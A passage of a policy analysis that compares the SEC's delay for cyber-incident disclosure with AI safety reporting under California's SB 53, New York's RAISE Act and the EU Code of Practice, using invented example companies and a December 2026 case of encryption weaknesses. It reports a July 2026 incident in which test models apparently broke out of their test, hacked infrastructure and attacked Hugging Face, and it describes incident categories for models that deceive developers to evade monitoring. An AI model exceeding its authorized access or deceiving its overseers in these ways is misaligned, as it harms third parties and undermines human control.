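Consumer Reports overstated the availability of the delay. Its letter says companies can delay when "national security or legal investigations require it," but the SEC deliberately refused an exception for investigations as such. The groups also cited a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which only 28 percent of companies hit by ransomware had called law enforcement, which implies that most ransomware victims have no investigation to protect. The survey doesn't show whether the delay works for companies that do call the FBI, and ransomware victims rarely have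 grounds for delay.

### Have filings led to further attacks?

SIFMA called the disclosure of an ongoing incident "a gift for other threat actors," who might exploit the same weakness or attack while the company is busy. The SEC accepted in 2023 that some such risk would remain. But the associations' letter names no company that was attacked again because of its filing, and no such case seems to be public.

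The lack of a known case is weak evidence that filings are safe, because a company might never learn how a second intruder chose it. Only about 50 companies have filed, which is also too few to reveal a moderate effect. Suppose one in twenty comparable companies suffers a second attack within a few months, and filing doubles the risk. Among 50 companies, that means five second attacks instead of two or three, a difference chance could easily produce. The delay also removes some of the most dangerous filings from the sample, so if it works, the remaining filings will look safer than the full set would have without it.

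Defenders of the rule reply that a filing can be too general to help an attacker. The associations' complaint that early filings contain nothing investors can act on partly supports this. But the associations could still be right that filings help attackers and not investors, because a single vague sentence can alert an intruder and be useless to a shareholder. Filings may also be getting less vague. Greenberg Traurig found that recent reports, especially under Item 1.05, give more detail about the affected systems and stolen data than the first ones did. Consumer Reports, which credited the same observation to Debevoise, counted this as progress for investors. The added detail also weakens the argument that filings are too general to be dangerous.

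The consumer groups pointed out that the attacks on the software company SolarWinds, the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the payment processor Change Healthcare all became public well before anyone had finished the repairs or the investigations, and that both continued. Colonial and Change Healthcare had to shut down services that the public depended on, so they could not have kept their attacks quiet for long. SolarWinds is the better example because its intruders were spying, but publicity could have harmed that investigation even though it continued.

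### Extortion and the MeridianLink complaint

Ransomware groups usually threaten to publish stolen data or to leave a company's systems locked. The associations say that Item 1.05 lets these groups also threaten to report the victim to the SEC for hiding the attack.

In their petition, the associations wrote that attackers had used the rule as leverage "in multiple instances," but the supporting note cites only AlphV, a ransomware group that filed an SEC complaint in November 2023 against its own victim, the lending-software company MeridianLink, for not disclosing a breach. SIFMA cites a November 15 news report of the complaint, but no company had to comply with Item 1.05 until December 18, so MeridianLink could not yet have violated it. The associations' press release describes the complaint as coming "after the rule was enacted," which is correct if it means the SEC's vote in July but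 omits that companies did not yet have to comply.

The complaint shows that criminals had noticed the rule and thought it might frighten a victim. Consumer Reports doubted that the threat would put much pressure on companies. If an attack is immaterial, the company has nothing to report, and if it is material, the company must disclose it anyway, so the company has no reason to pay for the attacker's silence.

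That reasoning works once a company knows whether the attack is material. Before then, the threat is stronger. Suppose attackers threaten to report Larkfield Logistics, the invented freight company, to the SEC five days after breaking in. Larkfield is still assessing the damage in good faith and has broken no rule, but a complaint could lead the SEC to question it during an emergency. Paying the attackers would help little, since Larkfield would still have to file if it found the attack material, and the attackers could complain anyway.

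A company with an official delay is better protected against attackers who threaten to report it to the SEC, because the SEC already has the Attorney General's written notice and would know that the silence was lawful. The delay can't stop the attackers from telling journalists. Repealing Item 1.05 wouldn't end the threats either, since criminals could still threaten to report a company for breaking state breach laws or misleading its investors.

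### What investors and customers lose during a delay

While a company waits, people buy its shares at a price that does not reflect the attack. F5's shares fell 13.2 percent in the five trading days after its delayed filing, so someone who had bought $10,000 of them just beforehand would have lost about $1,320, though the attack may not have caused all of the drop. If F5 had filed in September and the price had fallen as much then, the loss would have gone to the people who held the shares at that time instead of those who bought them in the following month. AT&T's shares rose slightly after its filing, so its delay may have cost buyers nothing.

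Customers lose the chance to protect themselves. AT&T's customers waited twelve weeks to learn that someone had copied records of whom they called. With earlier notice, a journalist might have warned a source, and others might have been more suspicious of a scam caller who mentioned people they knew. F5's customers had no patches to install before October, but if they had known about the theft, they could have restricted access to their equipment and searched it for intruders.

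Private warnings can prevent some of this loss if a supplier has only a few hundred business customers, but a phone company can hardly warn nearly all its subscribers in confidence.

The consumer groups object even more strongly to letting every company delay disclosure until it has repaired the damage, because the public might then wait many months. They cited IBM's average of 258 days to contain a breach, but that includes the time before the victim notices the breach, so the wait after discovery would be much shorter. Rapid7, which proposed a stricter version of such a delay in 2022, thought 30 days was usually enough.

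Disclosure can also help companies besides the filer. Consumer Reports argued that a series of filings can reveal that a criminal group is targeting one industry, or that several victims used the same supplier. It cited a Verizon report in which 30 percent of breaches involved a third party, up from 15 percent a year earlier. That figure shows how often a warning might be useful to others, but Consumer Reports did not identify a company that had avoided an attack by reading another company's Form 8-K.

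Investor groups have said less about the delay itself. The Council of Institutional Investors asked for an exception for law enforcement or national security when the SEC proposed the rule, and it now seems content with the result. Its members have about $5.2 trillion in assets and include some of the investors who would be trading at the wrong price during a delay. In its *SEC Solicitation of Public Comment on Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the Council said it was pleased that the final cybersecurity rules, including incident disclosure, matched its views. It thought companies had too little experience with the rules to justify a change. Its comments on cybersecurity deal mainly with Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

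### How share prices have reacted since 2023

The associations' claim that early filings are useless to investors can be tested, at least roughly, because share prices should hardly move if the filings contain no news. Maxwell Block of Johns Hopkins University tested this in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025). For each Item 1.05 filing, he compared the previous day's closing share price with the price five trading days after the filing, and tested whether the average change was below zero.

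According to Canary Research's *Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2026), Block found that small companies' shares fell by 7.49 percent on average. Canary described its own sample of 3,290 events as 60 times larger than Block's, which implies that he had about 55 filings, only some of them from small companies. With so few filings, one or two very bad weeks can change the average a great deal. Block also measured price changes without adjusting for the market, so a market-wide fall in the same week would count as a reaction to the filing.

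Canary applied the same method to its larger sample of 3,290 events and found an average fall of just 0.41 percent, which was not statistically significant. But only about 50 companies have ever filed under Item 1.05, so nearly all of those events must have been something else. The brief is also self-published. It gives a reason to distrust the 7.49 percent figure but no better estimate of how Item 1.05 filings affect prices.

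Research on earlier attacks is just as divided. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* covers 776 incidents at US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022 and reports typically negative reactions, which varied with the severity of the attack and the credibility of the news. Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, studied the same years and found no statistically significant reaction across the market. They corrected for two problems that can make a chance result look real. Share prices swing more than usual when news breaks, and different companies' shares tend to rise and fall together, so 100 incidents provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would. Their result casts some doubt on the average fall of 0.84 percent that the SEC relied on in 2023.

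A small average effect would be unsurprising under Item 1.05, since most of the companies in Debevoise's count never identified a material impact. If the average is small, a month's delay usually costs investors little, but it can cost them a lot in an exceptional case such as F5's. Cases dangerous enough for a delay may well be exceptional in other ways too. No study has compared prompt filings with delayed ones, and the two known delays are too few for a useful comparison.

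A fall in share price would not support the associations' claim that filing harms companies, either. Investors may be reacting to the attack itself, and they would eventually have learned of many attacks without the rule.

### Has the SEC proposed to change Item 1.05?

Some SEC commissioners are sympathetic to the petition. SEC chair Paul Atkins has signaled doubts about whether Item 1.05 is useful or necessary, according to Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025). DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025) noted that the petition's concerns match those of Peirce and Uyeda, who voted against the rule in 2023. Both were still commissioners in early 2026, when Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K and invited comments.

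So far the SEC has given priority to other rules. In May 2026 it proposed extending lighter disclosure requirements to many more companies and raising the market value at which a company counts as a large filer from $700 million to $2 billion (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*). In June it proposed withdrawing its 2024 climate disclosure rule (SBA Office of Advocacy, *SEC's Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*). On November 13 it proposed simpler disclosure of executive pay. None of these proposals appears to change Item 1.05.

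Repealing Item 1.05 would take time even if the SEC began now. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains that the public has 60 days to comment on the pay disclosure proposal once it appears in the Federal Register, and that companies must follow the old rules until new ones take effect. On a similar timetable, Item 1.05 would probably remain in force well into 2027.

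The rule could lose force sooner than that. Covington expected the SEC's staff to give it less attention. A company that does not expect the SEC to question a slow materiality assessment has less reason to request a delay through the FBI.

### What would happen to the delay without Item 1.05?

If Item 1.05 were removed, the delay would disappear too, because the Attorney General can postpone only what that item requires. Tessaly Software, the invented company with the unpatched flaw, could wait for its patch without asking anyone. Larkfield Logistics could also stay silent, even though its filing would not endanger anyone.

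SIFMA argues that investors would still have enough protection because companies could report attacks voluntarily under Item 8.01, their regular reports would have to cover material risks and events, and Regulation FD would prevent them from telling favored investors first. But Regulation FD only covers selective disclosure, so a company that tells no investors doesn't violate it.

The associations also note that companies have shifted from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01. They put the number of Item 8.01 cyber filings since the staff's May 2024 guidance at about 50, and say Item 1.05 filings fell by more than half in 2025. But the guidance asked companies to report immaterial incidents under Item 8.01 instead of Item 1.05, so the shift mainly shows that they complied, not that they would volunteer bad news about material attacks. In *Chair Atkins Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), CFA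 Institute, an association of investment professionals, called it "often wishful thinking" to expect disclosure without specific rules, because managers have a conflict of interest and investors can't know what a company has left out. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, prefers a general materiality standard to requirements on particular topics such as cybersecurity.

Without Item 1.05, a company would often not have to consider disclosing an attack until its next regular report. With quarterly reports, that would usually be within three or four months, close to the 133 days that Tessaly could wait under the longest delay without an SEC order. But according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, the SEC has been considering moving to half-yearly reports. A company could then stay silent for six months or more without any finding that disclosure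 was dangerous.

The government could still ask a company to keep quiet, but nobody would have to put the reasons in writing, notify the SEC or set an end date. A company that kept quiet at an agent's informal request might also have no document to show its shareholders, whereas AT&T and F5 could both cite an official determination to explain why they had waited.

The SEC could address the associations' strongest complaint, that four business days is too short to get a decision, without repealing Item 1.05. It could pause the deadline for a few days while the Justice Department considers a request for delay, and still require the company to file if the Department refuses. In their letter, the associations instead ask that, if Item 1.05 survives, there be a clear statement that existing legal protection for forward-looking statements covers companies' early estimates of an attack's effects.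 That would reduce the risk of lawsuits but wouldn't give anyone more time.

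## What must AI developers disclose now, and can they postpone it?

California requires the companies that train the most capable AI models to report the most serious safety incidents to the state confidentially and to publish documents about their models' risks. Companies can remove sensitive passages from those documents, but the law has no delay provision like Item 1.05(c). New York's version of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice calls for faster incident reports and also has no such provision. A developer that is also a public company must follow the SEC's rule too, and the Attorney General can delay only the report required by that rule.

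### Confidential reports, redactions and delays

With a confidential report, the developer promptly tells a government agency about an incident, but the public may never hear of it. With a redaction, the public can read a document on time, but the developer has no deadline for disclosing the missing parts. Under a dated delay, the public sees only part of the information, or none, at first, then gets everything the law requires by a fixed day.

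Suppose an AI developer discovers in testing that its newest model can break into a common water-pump controller. If it tells an emergency agency in confidence, officials can warn the utilities, but customers and researchers learn nothing. If it publishes its results without naming the controller, readers learn that the model is dangerous but may never learn which product it can attack. If it waits 30 days, until the manufacturer has a patch, and then publishes everything, attackers gain little and the public ends up fully informed.

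Item 1.05(c) lets a company delay disclosure for a specified period. Instruction 4 lets a company leave technical details out of its Form 8-K. This is closer to a redaction, except that the company doesn't have to show where it left something out.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

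A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report on matters such as the model's intended uses.

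Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

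A frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
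- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the behavior

A developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

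Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, which is similar to the rationale for the SEC's delay. But Item 1.05(c) requires a finding about each case, while California keeps every report confidential with no end date, even if publishing it would be harmless. Officials can share reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information. If it has received only two or three reports that year, it may have to omit nearly all the detail to keep the developers anonymous.

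### What can a developer redact?

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes, such as its framework and transparency reports. A redaction must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law.

Under California's law, an AI developer decides for itself what to withhold. It doesn't have to ask an official first, show that publication poses a substantial risk, or weigh that risk against the benefits. It can also withhold a trade secret whose publication would endanger nobody. By contrast, a company that wants to delay disclosure under the SEC's rule must convince the Justice Department within days, and commercial secrecy would not help its case.

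The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published document, but only to the extent that the concerns behind the redaction permit. Penhallow might write that it had removed the name of an industrial product to protect public safety, because the manufacturer had no patch. If that description would lead attackers to the product, Penhallow could make it vaguer. In an extreme case, it could perhaps leave the description out, and readers would not know that anything was missing.

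Penhallow must also keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 does not require it to give that information to anyone, though the state's attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This penalty is hard to enforce against unnecessary redactions, because someone must first suspect that a redaction was unnecessary without seeing the text that would prove it.

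Redactions do not expire under SB 53. Once the manufacturer has patched the controller, Penhallow no longer has its reason for hiding the name, but it has no duty to restore the name. After five years, it could delete the unredacted original.

Developers may not need to redact much, because SB 53 requires only summaries of their risk assessments. If they leave dangerous details out of a summary, they have no redaction to explain. But the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Penhallow could therefore omit the controller's name but could not imply that its tests had found nothing.

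### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's governor signed a first version of the state's law in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident and its rules on redaction.

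New York's act differs from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Item 1.05 gives companies a reason to delay their determination, and the second starting point removes that reason for developers. The act doesn't specify that the earlier date counts, but that is the more natural reading. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The penalty for a repeat violation by a large developer is up to $3 million.

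New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its first annual report of anonymized information is due in 2028. But the new office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information about an incident after it has occurred. If it ever required developers to publish incident reports, it would have to decide how to handle those that would be dangerous to make public.

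Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

Congress could override these state laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed displacing state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. California was still deciding how to implement SB 53 in November, when Ziosi and colleagues examined its progress in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

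If Congress or a federal agency adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as those of California and New York, the two states can let developers comply by following the federal rules instead. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their reports.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers can sign it or show compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission can enforce the rules for these models from August 2, 2026, according to the same overview. The Commission has also published an incident report form that follows the Code's list of what a report should include (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published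 reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

Under the Code, the deadline depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The Code makes an exception for "exceptional circumstances," which it does not define. The report goes to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

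Signatories also give the AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time they put it on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards from the summary, without marking or justifying what they removed. This looks weaker than California's rule, but the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, whereas in California only the developer has a complete copy.

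The Code lets a signatory send the regulator's copy of its model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim version. The delay is meant to avoid holding up the model's release, not to address the dangers of publication.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice | Item 1.05 (SEC) |
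|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary | In force for public companies |
| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A serious incident involving the model | A material cybersecurity incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Four business days after the materiality determination |
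| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in the 24-hour cases | Department of Financial Services, or another authority in the 24-hour cases | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The SEC and the public |
| What the public sees of an incident | Anonymized annual information | Anonymized annual information, from 2028 | Nothing | The company's report |
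| What the developer can leave out of published documents | Trade secrets; details that threaten its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same as in California | Details that would undermine safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Technical details that would impede its response or repairs |
| Confidential report to government | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dated delay of publication | No | No | No | Yes, if the Attorney General finds a substantial risk |

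### When does Item 1.05 apply to an AI developer?

Item 1.05 applies to companies that have to file Form 8-K. These already include Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which all train AI models. The rule doesn't apply to private developers, however dangerous their models are.

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, Fortune reported, but that filing does not by itself bring the company under Item 1.05. The duty to file Form 8-K begins when the SEC declares the registration statement effective, normally just before the shares start trading. Anthropic doesn't appear to have reached that point by early December.

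In the meantime, a serious breach would not trigger the four-day disclosure deadline, but Anthropic could be liable to investors if it sold them shares under a prospectus that omitted the breach. Item 1.05(c) would not excuse the omission, so if disclosure would be dangerous, Anthropic's safest course would be to postpone the offering.

Once Anthropic is listed, the rule may affect it more than its larger rivals. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a breach that damaged one AI model might matter little to Alphabet's shareholders but a great deal to Anthropic's.

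### Stolen model weights

The theft of a model's weights clearly fits the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident because the thief, whether a foreign intelligence service or an employee, obtains information from the company's systems without authorization. Theft of the weights from a cloud provider's servers would also count, and the provider, if listed, would have to consider whether it had a material incident of its own.

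Such a theft would very probably be material for a company that sells access to its models. The thief could run a copy without paying for the training, and customers might doubt that their data was safe. If Anthropic were publicly listed, it would have to report a material theft under Item 1.05 unless it obtained a delay.

California might receive no report of stolen model weights, because SB 53 counts the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. New York uses the same definition. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that includes property damage, but it only helps determine which employees are protected. The EU Code requires developers to report the theft itself within five days.

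### A model that exceeds its authorized access

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models hacked the infrastructure around the test and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

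The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident does not require a human intruder. If OpenAI had been a listed company, the breakout could have qualified, because the models went beyond the targets OpenAI had set them and interfered with systems it was using. The attack on Hugging Face came through OpenAI's systems, but the definition also requires danger to the reporting company's own systems or information, and the information belonged to Hugging Face. The attack could still have made the breakout more important to OpenAI's investors if it led to lawsuits or lost customers. Booth described the immediate consequences as limited, so OpenAI might reasonably have found the incident immaterial.

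SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks that was a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The category for deceptive models is a closer fit, but breaking through a barrier doesn't necessarily deceive the developer, and the behavior would also have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state does not appear to have amended it since.

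The EU Code fits this kind of event better because it expressly includes cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories must report within five days.

### A dangerous capability found in testing

Penhallow's discovery about the pump controller is not a cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05, because its staff were authorized to run the test and nothing happened to its systems or data. The four-day deadline therefore would not apply, even if the news would move Penhallow's share price. Penhallow could choose to announce the finding under Item 8.01, and it might have to mention the finding as a business risk in its regular reports.

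The finding isn't a critical safety incident in California or New York either. Penhallow's disclosure duties depend mostly on what it does with the model. If it is a large developer and releases the model, it must summarize its assessment of any catastrophic risk in the transparency report, where it can redact the controller's name. If it uses the model only internally, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any such assessment, but that summary might not be due for three months. If it never releases or uses the model, SB 53 doesn't require it to report the finding to anyone.

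The EU Code also requires a developer to update its report on a model already on the market if a new finding seriously undermines the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must do this within a "reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The public might see a revised summary later.

Penhallow therefore has no publication deadline to postpone while it keeps the model unreleased. It could wait for the manufacturer's patch, then release the model and publish its transparency report on the same day. If it discovered the capability after release, it could no longer delay the release, but SB 53 wouldn't require a new transparency report until Penhallow released another model or substantially modified this one.

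## Would a similar delay suit AI safety disclosures?

A delay like the SEC's would suit an AI safety disclosure when some foreseeable event, such as a patch or an arrest, will make publication safe. It would be a poor fit for findings about biological weapons, because no patch can remove that danger. Most AI incidents also don't have to be published, so there is not yet a required disclosure to delay. No legislator, regulator or developer appears to have proposed a version of Item 1.05(c) for AI, so most of this comparison is inferred from how the SEC's rule works.

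Developers already hold back dangerous findings by informal agreement with the government. The clearest case became public in the first week of December 2026.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods, so a software maker cannot simply patch them. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when." They did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

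Private talks between the government and the developers began in the summer and stayed secret for months, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work.

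The public first heard of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement. As Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026), the agencies said the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but did "not present an immediate and widespread threat." The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies say post-quantum methods do not share the weaknesses.

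Advice specific enough to protect people will usually show attackers roughly where to look, and the NSA's advice gave away part of what the government was withholding. The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. By the next day Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, had studied which methods the guidance flagged. He inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer, according to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin noted that the NSA still accepts RSA, an older method, if the keys are long enough. This suggested to him that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem on which RSA probably depends.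 The government has confirmed neither guess.

The vagueness of the warnings also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while investors tried to make sense of them. Soghoian complained that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, named no affected algorithms. He also complained that the experts who knew more had, as he understood it, promised secrecy. He feared a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems. A precise warning might have caused panic too, so it is hard to know how much of the damage came from the vagueness.

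The SEC's worry about informed trading also applies here. Anyone at the companies or in the government who had known since the summer could have bet against cryptocurrencies before the warnings, though it is not known whether anyone did.

### What could have been published, and when?

No law seems to have required Anthropic or OpenAI to publish the weaknesses, because they were found in testing and nothing had happened to the companies' own systems. Suppose a law had required publication but allowed a delay like the SEC's.

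By December, the companies could have disclosed without further delay that the weaknesses existed, which algorithms they affected, which remained safe and what users should do. Withholding the names of the affected algorithms protected little once Valsorda had plausibly guessed them from official guidance. In the summer, a short delay in naming them might have been reasonable, to give the government and the largest internet companies time to prepare. The companies should withhold the methods of attack much longer, because publishing them would save an adversary most of the work.

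The move to post-quantum cryptography is the natural point to end that wait, but it does not remove all the danger. In the press release that Schneier quotes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New encryption cannot protect messages that have already been recorded. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas few people will care by then who can read their shopping history. A workable rule would therefore end the delay when the most important systems have switched, and accept some remaining risk to old messages.

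Even that would take longer than the 120 days the SEC's rule allows without an exemptive order. If the delay had started on December 2, it would have to end by April 1, 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner, but they are probably faster than most. The NSA's timetable for national security systems has a January 1 deadline, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), but the timetable does not cover banks or hospitals.

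Some of the companies' other findings would not have needed a delay. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use.

### What critics and experts have proposed

The warnings prompted some suggestions about how such disclosures should work, though none that set a fixed period for the delay.

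Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Her example is another Anthropic finding, on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic shared it privately with several cryptographers in November and published it on November 30. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers, assessed it and found no practical threat to the standards in use. Readers had an expert opinion almost as soon as they had the finding. This was an easy case because the finding turned out to be harmless. Knodel does not say who would have decided how long to withhold it if the panel had found a practical attack.

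Soghoian is more concerned with who decides, and thinks that people outside the intelligence agencies and the wider national security establishment should take part in any decision to keep a vulnerability secret. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the public about security flaws it finds. He thinks this process favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

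The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). An auditor could learn of a dangerous finding before the public does. But the SEC's delay depends on a legal deadline for disclosure, which a voluntary accord can't create.

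### Which parts of the SEC's rule carry over?

The biggest gap is that AI developers have few firm deadlines for publishing safety disclosures. The SEC's delay works because a company must still file on time if its request for a delay goes unanswered. If a legislature copied only the delay for AI, there would be few required disclosures to delay. It would first have to require something like a short public notice within 15 days of a serious incident.

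The Justice Department's test would work well for AI too. The harm from publication often depends on whether readers can get hold of the model. Penhallow, the invented developer, has a model that can break into a water-pump controller. A prompt that gets past the model's safeguards is nearly useless to outsiders before release, but any customer who reads it can use it once the model is on sale. Publishing a detail can therefore go from safe to dangerous when the model is released, whereas software flaws usually become less dangerous over time as users install the patch.

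Using an outside decision maker would depart from California's law, which leaves redactions to the developer. A legislature could require outside approval for redactions without creating a new duty to publish.

Disclosure by default is the part of the SEC rule least suited to AI safety disclosures. It carries little risk under the SEC rule because an Item 1.05 filing contains so little technical detail. If an AI law required full test results, the same default could irreversibly put part of a weapon design online because an official was slow to answer a request for delay.

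A safer default would split the disclosure into two parts. The developer would publish a short notice on time unless an official had approved a delay. It would leave out any details it had identified as dangerous until an official decided whether to release them, within, say, ten business days. A developer could misuse this by calling an embarrassing detail dangerous, but that would delay its disclosure by only about two weeks.

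The SEC's fixed delay periods suit a software flaw that a company can patch within weeks, but some AI hazards will last for years, as the encryption weaknesses show. Allowing more short periods, each requiring a new written decision, would be better than allowing one long period at the start.

Partial release should work better for AI test results than for break-ins, where even one sentence can alert the intruder. A test result usually consists of a conclusion, such as "this model can attack industrial equipment," and the details needed to reproduce it. The public mostly needs the conclusion, but the reaction to the NSA's guidance suggests that readers can sometimes work out the details from the conclusion.

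### Why a delay might beat a redaction

A delay ends unless someone renews it, whereas a redaction under California's law can last forever. With a delay, Penhallow would eventually have to publish the pump controller's name or persuade an official that publication was still dangerous.

The decision to delay disclosure would also move from the developer to an outside official. A bad test result can scare customers, help competitors or disrupt a share sale, so a developer has commercial reasons to conclude that the result is too dangerous to publish, and it may sincerely believe this. An official would make mistakes too, but they would not consistently favor withholding results.

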